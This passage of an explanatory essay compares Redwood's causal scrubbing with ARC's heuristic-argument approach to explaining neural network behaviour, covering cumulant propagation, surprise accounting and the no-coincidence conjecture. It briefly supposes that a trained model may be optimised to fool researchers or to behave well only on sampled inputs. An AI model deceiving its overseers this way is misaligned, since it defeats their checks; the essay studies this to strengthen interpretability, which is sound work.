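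This suggests a broader default than E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is to presume that the joint cumulant of n quantities is zero unless someone has pointed out an interaction among them. For two quantities, the joint cumulant is the covariance, so this is the original presumption. For three, it gives the approximation that covariance propagation uses, because all cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero.

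Cumulant propagation applies this default throughout a circuit. An argument is now a list of groups of nodes, of any size, and the method sets the cumulants of all other groups to zero. In the example with W, an argument that includes the group (W, z₁, z₂) and the smaller groups needed to compute its cumulant gives the correct answer of 1. Being selective matters even more than it did with pairs, because a thousand nodes have more than 160 million groups of three. For large groups, a well-chosen list can allow a calculation to finish in reasonable time when it otherwise never could.

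Cumulant propagation has every property on the 2022 list except respect for proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for the mean of a square. Fixing this was Christiano and colleagues' research priority for formalising the presumption of independence. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and offered cumulant propagation mainly to illustrate what a heuristic argument could look like.

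### Attempts to pin the estimator down

One response was to look for another property a good estimator should have. The 2024 paper starts from the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from what it has already taken into account. If one could predict that the next argument would probably raise an estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

The simplest version is iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set contained in it. Then

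Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

In the square root example, the estimate after one proof is 90.5. Given only that proof, the best guess of the estimate after the second proof should also be 90.5. The law of iterated expectations guarantees the same thing for ordinary probabilities. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with other estimates based on the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, adding some multiple of those other estimates would improve the first one.

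Both properties are awkward to use because they require the estimator to estimate its own output. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form Ẽ(Y, Π) and returning Ẽ(Y, Π′) as a special case, without getting better at estimating anything else. The equations also give little guidance on how the program should handle simple inputs, which is what a designer would most like to know.

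Christiano and colleagues therefore try an objective version called accuracy. Over a chosen probability distribution of expressions like the one in question, the estimator's errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This avoids the self-reference, but they have trouble merging several estimates into one.

Their second test case is the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the results for every possible choice. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. For large matrices the exact calculation is intractable, but different presumptions of independence give quick estimates:

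| What the estimate takes into account | Estimate for this matrix |
|---|---|
| Only the average of all the entries | 10.125 |
| One entry must come from each row | 9 |
| One entry must come from each column | 9 |

One natural way to merge the estimates fails the accuracy test, although it gives the exact answer here. It starts from 10.125 and multiplies by 9/10.125 once for each of the other two facts, which gives 8. Linear regression passes the test, but it can give a negative estimate even when the matrix has no negative entries and its permanent therefore can't be negative. This happens, for example, with a 3 × 3 matrix that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

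In the other test case, the expected product of many jointly Gaussian variables, finding the exactly accurate linear combination of two reasonable estimates is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. An approximate method works in some cases, but can take exponentially long when the estimates being merged are nearly the same. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, and an estimator meant for any mathematical expression shouldn't depend on one. The paper concludes that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two earlier properties, and offers no satisfactory replacement.

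An estimator can have both linearity and respect for proofs in a restricted setting. Eric Neyman, a co-author of both papers, studied one for logic circuits that treats the two requirements as constraints and uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them. However, uninformative arguments can change its estimates. I think this is a serious failure, because it shows that an estimator can be consistent with every proof it receives and still have no sensible way to weigh evidence.

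### From circuits to neural networks

ARC's more recent work makes progress on a narrower problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed activation function to every resulting number. The weights are random, as they are before training begins, and the inputs are Gaussian. The method estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

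The activation function is the difficult part. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0, the average output is about 0.4 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.8 when it is 2. So even a method meant to estimate only means has to track the spread of the values to some extent.

The algorithm first chooses the largest order of cumulant to track, K. The input's cumulants are known exactly, and the algorithm updates them layer by layer:

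1. At a matrix multiplication, it combines the incoming cumulants using the weights. This step adds no new error.
2. At an activation function, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian input, called a Hermite expansion. It uses the early terms to compute the outgoing cumulants and drops the rest.
3. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

It is usually safe to drop terms that involve different neurons. In a layer of n neurons, the covariance between two of them is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for a layer of 256, and its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, so applying the method directly leaves large errors. Wu and colleagues fix this by handling powers of a single neuron's activation separately. When K = 2, for example, they compute the variance of each activation exactly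 for a Gaussian input and approximate only the covariances between different neurons.

For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, they prove that the best version of their method beats random sampling when the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their method takes time proportional to n/ε². The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so estimates for unusual networks can still be poor. The method also did better than sampling in their experiments with ReLU networks.

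This is good evidence that the presumption of independence can produce accurate estimates of a network's average output, at least where there is a mathematical reason to expect most interactions to be small. The algorithm doesn't solve the problem posed in 2022, because it tracks cumulants according to a fixed scheme, whereas a general estimator would accept arguments about which interactions matter in a particular network. The theorems also don't cover the large, specific correlations that training can create but random weights would almost never produce. As of 2026, there seems to be no general estimator with all six properties, and no agreement on a further property that would identify the right one.

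## What does each standard count as a complete explanation?

The same explanation can be complete by one standard and incomplete by the other. Under causal scrubbing, an explanation is complete when making all the activation swaps that the hypothesis permits barely changes the average of f, the measure of the behaviour being explained. Under ARC's approach, it is complete when a short argument makes the behaviour unsurprising.

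### Explanations that pass for free

The simplest way to pass causal scrubbing is to offer the model's own computational graph as the interpretation, with every node paired with itself. The algorithm may then replace an activation only with another of exactly the same value, so the loss recovered is 100% even though the researcher has explained nothing.

The researcher can also pass by rewriting G as a lookup table with one row per input and putting the same table in I. If the model's loss is 0 on every input, she can pass with a hypothesis that explains even less. G includes the calculation of the loss, so she can rewrite G as the constant 0. Her hypothesis is then that no part of the network matters, which is true of the rewritten graph.

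Redwood presents causal scrubbing as a check on whether a given interpretation is faithful, with no guarantee that the interpretation describes a mechanism. Other things being equal, Redwood prefers more specific explanations, but it left the definition of specificity out of scope. So even when a hypothesis scores well, someone must judge separately whether it is specific enough to be useful.

### Same answers, different algorithm

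Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small hand-built graphs whose correct explanation they already knew. One graph takes two digits from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and computes whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. They tested the hypothesis that it computes whether x₀ is greater than x₁, treating the whole calculation as a single node. The two comparisons always agree for positive numbers. The scrubbed error was 0, the same as for the correct description, compared with an error of 0.49 for shuffled labels.

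They object that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between extensionally equivalent hypotheses, which give the same output for every input in the dataset. Such hypotheses may give different outputs for other inputs. For example, when x₀ is 2 and x₁ is −1, x₀ is greater than x₁, but 1/x₀ is not less than 1/x₁. A researcher who thought the graph compared the two numbers directly, rather than their reciprocals, would predict the wrong output. Scheurer and colleagues write that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it."

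A commenter on the post replied that this is true of single nodes but not of hypotheses in general. Someone who claims only that one node sorts a list learns nothing about whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort, two standard sorting algorithms. But if she gives each step of quicksort its own node and the model actually uses mergesort, her hypothesis should fail the test. Scheurer and colleagues accepted this. They had wanted to point out that the distinction is easy to miss when one algorithm seems like the obvious way to compute something.

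One of their experiments supports the reply. In it, another graph adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and they tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits. All 24 orders produce the same total, so they are the same function overall. But each hypothesis had a node for every partial sum, and the scrubbed losses differed. Swapping x₀ and x₁ did not raise the loss, because the partial sums stay the same. A hypothesis that begins with x₃ + x₂ fails, because the program then chooses replacement inputs that match on x₃ + x₂, which leaves x₀ + x₁ free to change. The loss was 0 for the correct order and rose as the order became more wrong; for comparison, shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

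Causal scrubbing can distinguish between algorithms if a researcher tests a hypothesis specific enough to separate them. But a more specific hypothesis faces a harder test, so a researcher who wants a high score does best by staying vague. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a test of interpretations should ideally include a measure of specificity, and observe that a claim about every neuron leaves few or no rival implementations. Specificity alone isn't enough, though, because a copy of the network also makes a claim about every neuron and passes automatically. A useful measure would also have to penalize longer explanations.

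One of causal scrubbing's developers, commenting on the same post, regretted that Redwood had called the method a test of hypotheses. The developer preferred to describe it as a way to calculate one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does. A wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a correct one is weaker evidence for it because false hypotheses can also make true predictions, for example when errors cancel in the average.

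### Putting a price on an explanation

ARC's standard builds the charge for length into the score. In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, an argument π for a fact φ scores

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of φ given the argument, and |π| is the length of the argument in bits. With logarithms to base 2, −log Ẽ(φ, π) is the surprise that remains, also in bits. A certainty has 0 bits of surprise, a coin landing heads has 1, and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 has 10.

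For example, a circuit might output 1 on all 1,024 ten-bit inputs. Without any argument, the default is to treat each output as a separate coin flip, so the probability of 1,024 ones is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ and the score is −1,024. Checking every input would raise the probability to 1, but recording the check takes about one bit per input, so the score is again about −1,024. A shorter argument might point out that the circuit computes a value A in one place and NOT A in another, and joins them with an OR gate, so the output is always 1. If this takes 50 bits to point out, the score is −50.

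The exhaustive check is a valid proof, but it scores no better than having no explanation, because stating it takes as many bits as it removes.

Jacob Hilton of ARC revised the idea in a later post. As Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, sets it out,

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

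The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of times something in it worked out for no apparent reason, or the number of free parameters it has. One example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. It has two halves that receive the same inputs and a final gate that joins them.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
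|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs carries about 0.415 bits of surprise (log₂(4/3)) instead of 1. This single observation about the OR gate removes more than half of the total surprise, though it is far from proving that the output is always TRUE.

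The pattern of NOT gates makes corresponding wires in the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree. At the final gate, the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. Noting this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of wires, and saves barely more than that. It is worthwhile only when combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates. Together, the two patterns show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the final OR gate always has a TRUE input and outputs TRUE.

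To judge whether the total surprise could be reduced further, Hilton suggests comparing it with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. He built this circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other. The 23 bits account for the choices that this procedure forced, so there is no reason to expect a lower total unless a further pattern arose by chance. This comparison gives ARC a stopping rule, which causal scrubbing lacks. Applying it to a trained network would mean measuring how strongly training had selected for the behaviour, which is much harder than remembering how one built a circuit. Hilton expects that researchers would have to fit the explanation alongside the model during training.

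The bit counts also depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of alternatives. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if the alternatives are AND and OR, each equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits. The ranking in the table wouldn't change much, but for a real network nobody knows the right set of alternatives, and without one the surprise of an explanation has no definite value.

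Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing the model that compresses a dataset best. But given Hilton's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select the rule "always TRUE" regardless of the circuit that produced them, whereas surprise accounting is meant to explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

### Why sampling doesn't count

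ARC does not count a sampled average as an explanation, however accurate it is, because it is an inductive estimate and not a deductive one. The average would stay the same if someone obfuscated the circuit by rewriting it to compute the same function in a way nobody could understand.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post on ARC's site whose writer speaks only for himself, gives a working rule for telling the two kinds of estimate apart: never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Its example is the function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (just over a billion).

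If the values of λ for 1,000 of these numbers add up to 40, the inductive estimate is 0.04, while the deductive one is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. We can pick the 1,000 numbers at random, since the rule only forbids drawing conclusions about the other numbers from these. The deductive estimate might be very inaccurate if the values are related in a way that nobody has noticed. ARC claims that in this case there is a further argument that would correct it.

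The rule also applies inside a network. If two neurons in different layers are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, that does not justify assuming they are correlated in general. By this standard, causal scrubbing is inductive, since its activations and its score both come from sampled runs. No step uses the weights to explain why an activation has the distribution it does.

In causal scrubbing, an explanation is a claim about a network's structure, and only the evidence for it is inductive. Causal scrubbing therefore does more than sample outputs. A plain circuit and an obfuscated version of it produce identical outputs, but a detailed hypothesis that passes on the plain circuit will generally fail on the obfuscated one.

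ARC is also willing to learn about a model's inputs from samples, since no calculation from the weights could show how often people ask the model for help with homework. It treats the model itself differently because training has optimised the model heavily to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. Causal scrubbing learns about both the model and the data from runs. That seems harmless for a parenthesis classifier, but it is a real weakness if the model could have learned to behave well on just the kind of inputs that researchers sample.

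### Does every regularity have an explanation?

ARC's standard is of little use if networks behave systematically for no reason that an argument could capture. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues presented a strong conjecture that every true mathematical statement has an argument that captures why it is true. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) replaces this conjecture with a narrower claim that someone might be able to prove or disprove.

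The heuristic arguments standard starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The reason needn't be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this pattern, but can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

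A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is outrageous. There are 1,024 ten-bit statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no further explanation.

ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. The circuit C takes a string of 3n bits and returns another string of the same length. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If C behaved like a random permutation, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. For general n, this probability is about e^(−2ⁿ).

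The conjecture is that there is an efficient program V, which takes a circuit and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Here "efficient" and "reasonably short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and V checks it, much as a proof checker checks a proof.

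An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC dropped it partly because V could verify this property without any advice explaining it, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if they all gave 1. The new property is harder to check by sampling, since each attempt to find a counterexample has only about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success. Another problem with the old version was that deep random circuits usually give the same output whatever the input, so a circuit that always gives 1 is not an outrageous coincidence.

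The 99% matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that short proofs exist even for claims that a problem has no solution, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC's verifier can make mistakes as long as it makes them on few random circuits, and some mistakes are unavoidable. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible structure has about a 1/e (37%) chance of having property P by luck. V has to accept the circuits that do, and presumably can't distinguish them from those that don't.

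So far there is little evidence. Neyman reports in a comment that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those generated in one particular way had very obvious structure that gave them the property. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because small circuits are easy to read. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) gives a proof that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, plus a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions. That would make the conjecture more useful if true and easier to refute if false. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

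Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, move from circuits towards neural networks. For "outrageous coincidence" to mean anything, a typical random network has to behave like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They show that, for wide networks with suitable settings, this requires an activation function σ that is nonlinear and whose average over a standard normal input is zero.

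The reason is how correlations change from layer to layer. If the signals for two inputs have correlation k at one layer, their correlation at the next is a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on, where the weight on 1 is zero only if σ averages to zero. If two inputs have correlation 0.5, a layer of ReLUs raises it to about 0.61, and further layers push it towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network treats almost all inputs alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the ReLU makes its average zero. The same layer then lowers the correlation to about 0.43, and further layers shrink it towards 0. Tanh needs no adjustment because its average is already zero.

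Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of the conjecture in which the circuits are random networks of this kind and the coincidence is that no input in a chosen set produces an all-negative output. They haven't shown that this version is true. If the conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and probably exist inside AI models.

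*Competing with sampling* describes how ARC turned in 2025 to the more tractable goal of outperforming random sampling, and the work on cumulants in random MLPs is part of that effort. The no-coincidence principle still matters for trained networks. If a network's behaviour is many standard deviations from an estimate that works on random networks, there ought to be a structural reason, and the estimator should be able to use that reason as advice. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure a potential "huge red flag." Until at least one such problem is fully understood, it is reasonable to treat the principle as a research bet.

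### Three test cases

The standards differ most clearly on cases where there is either no structure to find or no way to find it.

| Case | Causal scrubbing | Heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table offered as the explanation | Passes | Acceptable only if nothing cheaper exists |
| Obfuscated circuit | A claim about the whole function passes; a claim about the original steps generally fails | Unexplained until someone supplies the structure |
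| Randomly initialised network | "Nothing matters" passes | The default estimate is enough |

A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 can be described by a table of its 10,000 answers. The table passes causal scrubbing, and so would a correct account of how the network carries digits. Surprise accounting favours the account of carrying because it covers all 10,000 cases and is much shorter. If the network had instead memorised 10,000 unrelated phone numbers, there might be no explanation shorter than the table, and Hilton would then consider the table good enough. That seems right, since the only other mechanism to describe is how the network stores and retrieves the entries.

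Obfuscation is a harder problem for ARC. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. That need not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which only requires an explanation to exist, because whoever ran the obfuscation still has the original program and could offer it as the explanation. ARC's answer is to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before it becomes unreadable.

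A description of how a network was trained may be a very compact explanation of it. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that had no training set. But anyone using this explanation would have to repeat all of the training. ARC tentatively suggests supplementing the shortest program with a series of longer programs that run faster. A causal scrubbing hypothesis refers only to the trained network's computational graph, so the network's history plays no part in it.

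Under both standards, the average loss of a randomly initialised network needs no special explanation. The network's outputs are unrelated to the labels, so shuffling the outputs barely changes the loss. The hypothesis that nothing matters therefore passes causal scrubbing, although the percentage of loss recovered becomes meaningless because the original and shuffled losses are nearly the same. Under heuristic arguments, the default estimate of the loss should already be about right.

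SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly to produce 256 output bits. Christiano and colleagues presume independence, so they treat each bit as a fair coin flip and estimate a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros. Nobody has proved that the bits behave this way. The explanation is still complete in ARC's sense because nobody expects to find an argument that would noticeably change the estimate, and finding one would be a major event in cryptography.

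Redwood scores hypotheses on averages, partly to avoid having to explain noise. If a hypothesis had to reproduce the model's output on every input, researchers would have to explain whatever noise affects those outputs. They would even have to explain each arbitrary answer from an untrained network that does nothing interesting.

Commenters on the post by Scheurer and colleagues disagreed about whether to compare the original and scrubbed networks by their average loss. One wanted to compare their outputs on each input, since two networks can have the same average loss and very different outputs. Another defended the average, arguing that parts of a network may interfere with each other in ways that amount to random noise, and that understanding this noise wouldn't help anyone predict whether the model's main mechanism will work on new data. The first commenter replied that a component with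 no net effect on one dataset may be decisive on another. For example, a memorised rule left over from early in training might do no harm on the test set but ruin performance elsewhere.

The critic has the stronger argument when researchers want to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because they can't tell from an average over the old inputs which ignored components are really noise. If they only want to explain why the loss is low on D, the average is the right target.

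## What happens to correlations that the explanation leaves out?

Both standards treat any correlation that the explanation omits as absent. This can make the network look better or worse than it is, so an omission can cancel out another mistake in the explanation.

### What scrubbing preserves

A theorem from Redwood Research shows which relations survive scrubbing. It states that scrubbed inputs have maximum entropy under certain constraints. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. Maximising it under constraints gives a distribution that meets them and has no further structure.

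The theorem concerns the treeified interpretation, which has a separate copy of the input for each of its n paths to the output. Unimportant parts of the network get nodes here too, but these nodes have the same value on every input. An ordinary run uses a single input x, drawn from D, for all n copies. A scrubbed run uses n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. Let D̃ be the joint distribution of those n inputs, and for each node u of the interpretation, let in(u) be the list of values that enter u. Then:

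1. For every node u, P_D̃(in(u)) = P_D(in(u)). The values entering a node occur in the same combinations, and equally often, in scrubbed and ordinary runs.
2. Of all the distributions that satisfy these equations, D̃ has the greatest entropy H(x₁, …, xₙ).

Under the earlier hypothesis, a network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, checks whether the second does, and combines the results. Suppose the second number is always one more than the first. Scrubbing preserves how often both checks succeed together, because their results enter the same node of the interpretation. It also preserves how often each individual number occurs. But the network may receive 4 as the first number and 9 as the second, a pair that never occurs in the data. The hypothesis includes only the two checks, so scrubbing keeps no other link between the numbers.

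The proof works backwards from the output, one node at a time. Let X be the values entering a node, let Y be the node's output, and let Z be the other values that the proof has reached so far. Since X determines Y,

H(X, Z) = H(Y, Z) + H(X) − H(Y) − I(X; Z | Y).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much X and Z reveal about each other once Y is known. The constraints fix H(X) and H(Y), and the earlier steps have made H(Y, Z) as large as it can be. Mutual information is never negative, so H(X, Z) is greatest when the last term is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because the program uses only Y to draw new inputs for that node. If there are finitely many possible inputs, exactly one distribution reaches the maximum.

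So scrubbing makes X and Z independent given Y, which is weaker than making them independent outright. This matches a rule from Terence Tao that Christiano and colleagues quote as a precedent for their approach. When two events have an obvious correlation and nobody suspects any others, Tao treats the events as independent after accounting for the cause of that correlation. Causal scrubbing applies this rule by sampling, and a heuristic argument applies it by calculation.

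### One omission under both standards

Suppose a network predicts a number by adding the outputs of two nodes, U and V. U's output is off by a and V's by b, so the prediction is off by a + b and the loss is (a + b)². Let a and b each be +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. If their signs match on three quarters of the inputs, their covariance is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The loss is 4 when the signs match and 0 when they don't, so the average loss is 3.

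Suppose a hypothesis describes what U and V compute but leaves out their errors. Causal scrubbing takes a from one random input and b from another. The signs then match only half the time, and the average loss falls to 2.

A heuristic argument would use

E[(a + b)²] = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2Cov(a, b) = 2 + 2Cov(a, b).

Sparse covariance propagation uses zero for Cov(a, b) if the argument doesn't list that pair, so the estimate is also 2.

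Both methods still give 2 if the signs match on only a quarter of the inputs:

| Covariance of a and b | True average loss | Scrubbed loss | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the errors have a covariance of −0.5, they partly cancel in the real network. Scrubbing prevents this, so the loss rises and the researcher learns that the explanation is missing something. If the covariance is 0.5, the errors tend to reinforce each other in the real network, and scrubbing removes this defect.

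That improvement can hide a second mistake. Suppose the hypothesis also treats a useful component as unimportant, and scrubbing this component adds 1 to the loss. When the covariance is 0.5, the scrubbed loss is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the real network's loss. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it omits both a correlation and a useful component. A heuristic argument that left out the same correlation and component would also give 3.

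If the researcher then discovers the link between a and b and adds it to the hypothesis, the scrubbed loss rises from 3 to 4. The explanation is now more accurate but scores worse, so a search that kept the best-scoring hypothesis would discard the correction.

Ignoring a correlation can improve the network's score as well as worsen it, so a good score doesn't show that everything the hypothesis left out was harmless. Redwood had considered checking hypotheses on the assumption that ignoring correlations could only worsen the score, but gave several counterexamples.

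### How a false hypothesis can score well

A network may use a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other components that inhibit the rule when it would mislead. Redwood Research cites the "negative name mover" heads in GPT-2, which work against the heads that promote a particular name. On a dataset where the promoted name is always right, the negative heads only hurt performance. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing replaces their activations with ones from other texts, where they were mostly suppressing other names, so the right name gets more probability than it does in the original network.

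For example, suppose the rule of thumb lowers the loss from 5 to 3, the inhibitory heads raise it by 0.5, and an unknown component lowers it by 0.5. The real loss is 3. A hypothesis that includes only the rule of thumb also gives 3, so the researcher has no reason to look for the unknown component.

Comparing the outputs on each input, instead of the average loss, doesn't fully solve this. A network might add up the outputs of three components: sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x). A hypothesis with only one sin(x) component would match the network on every input but miss the other two components, which cancel out.

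**Interference.** A single neuron can represent two features at once, which makes the features interfere with each other. In a simplified version of Redwood's example, the task is to compute x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has only one neuron for the job, and computes

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

The error is 2x₁x₂, and its average square is 4. A sensible hypothesis is that the two squares matter and the interference term is noise. Scrubbing then replaces the interference term with its value on another random input. The term's size no longer depends on the current input, but the average squared error is still 4. This result seems right, since the network does nothing to compensate for the interference. If it did, scrubbing would disrupt the compensation and the loss would rise.

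But a researcher may also write 2x₁x₂ as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and draw the two halves from different inputs. The network still computes the same function, but the average squared error falls from 4 to 2 because two independent errors partly average out. Splitting the term into 100 equal pieces and drawing each from its own input would reduce the error to 0.04. This rewriting reveals nothing new about the network, but it lets an explanation leave out something useful and still score no worse than before. Redwood Research reports that a version of this problem occurred in one of its experiments on the parenthesis classifier.

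A heuristic argument can contain the same error. If it includes the variance of each half of the interference term but omits the covariance between the halves, the estimate is also 2. Adding the fact that the halves are identical corrects the estimate.

If two features are perfectly correlated in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which one a node represents. Suppose every photograph of a wolf in the dataset has snow in it, and no other photograph does. Grouping photographs by "contains a wolf" or by "contains snow" gives the same two groups, so both hypotheses permit the same swaps. A researcher could label a snow detector as a wolf detector and still get a perfect score.

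A strong correlation causes nearly the same problem as a perfect one. If half of the photographs contain snow and the wrong label disagrees with the right one on 1% of each group, only about 2% of swaps change whether the picture contains snow, so the loss may barely change. Redwood Research notes that how much this matters depends on the kind of reliability researchers need. It could matter a lot if the network will later see wolves on grass.

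A heuristic argument, by contrast, calculates what the node responds to from the weights, so it doesn't depend on the researcher's name for the node. But the weights don't show that wolves and snow occur together in the photographs. If the description of the inputs omits this fact, the presumption of independence implies that a snow detector is useless for finding wolves, and the estimated loss will be much too high.

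**A hypothesis that supplies the answer.** Redwood's most striking counterexample is a guessing game. The input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, with each mode equally common. The model must give the last bit of the number's hash, which is as good as a coin flip to anyone who can't compute the hash, or else answer "I don't know." The scores are:

| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
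|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes should guess in EASY mode, where a guess scores 0.5 on average, and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, where a guess scores −5. Its average score is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

One false hypothesis is that the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. This hypothesis treats the model as a single node, so scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that would produce the same answer if the hypothesis were true.

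Suppose the original input is HARD and the correct bit is 1. Half of the replacements are other HARD inputs whose correct bit is 1, where the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs where the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10. The average score in HARD mode rises from 0 to 5, and the model never gets the −20 penalty.

In EASY mode, half of the replacements are HARD inputs, which produce "I don't know" and a score of 0. The rest produce an ordinary guess, worth 0.5. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed score is

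(5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625,

more than ten times the model's real score.

The program computed the correct bit to choose a replacement input, and that choice passed the answer to the model. The model itself gained no ability to compute hashes. The hypothesis also leaves out the mode's effect on how readily the model guesses.

A researcher who requires the scrubbed score to match the original would notice a gap this large. Shuffling the model's outputs gives an average of −1.125, so the hypothesis recovers 273% of the performance. In a larger model, though, the extra 2.375 points could offset the loss from omitting something that matters elsewhere.

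An argument in sparse covariance propagation can't insert a false fact in this way, because it lists covariances without supplying their values. Someone could still bias the estimate by choosing a one-sided list, but they couldn't make the estimator treat the model as if it had information about the hash.

### Omissions in heuristic estimates

Christiano and colleagues ran into an omitted correlation in their own method for estimating the total weight of a graph's Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point of the graph exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. They imagine drawing edges at random, with heavier edges more likely, and treat the requirement that one edge enters each point as independent of the requirement that one edge leaves each point.

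For many kinds of graph, this worked better than using either requirement alone. But when the weights followed a power law, so that a few edges were far heavier than the rest, it did much worse than an estimate that used neither requirement. This happened because the imaginary draw often picked the same heavy edge twice, which violates both requirements at once, so they tend to fail together.

The correction is to treat the requirements as independent only among draws with no repeated edge:

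P(both) ≈ P(one in) × P(one out) / P(no repeats).

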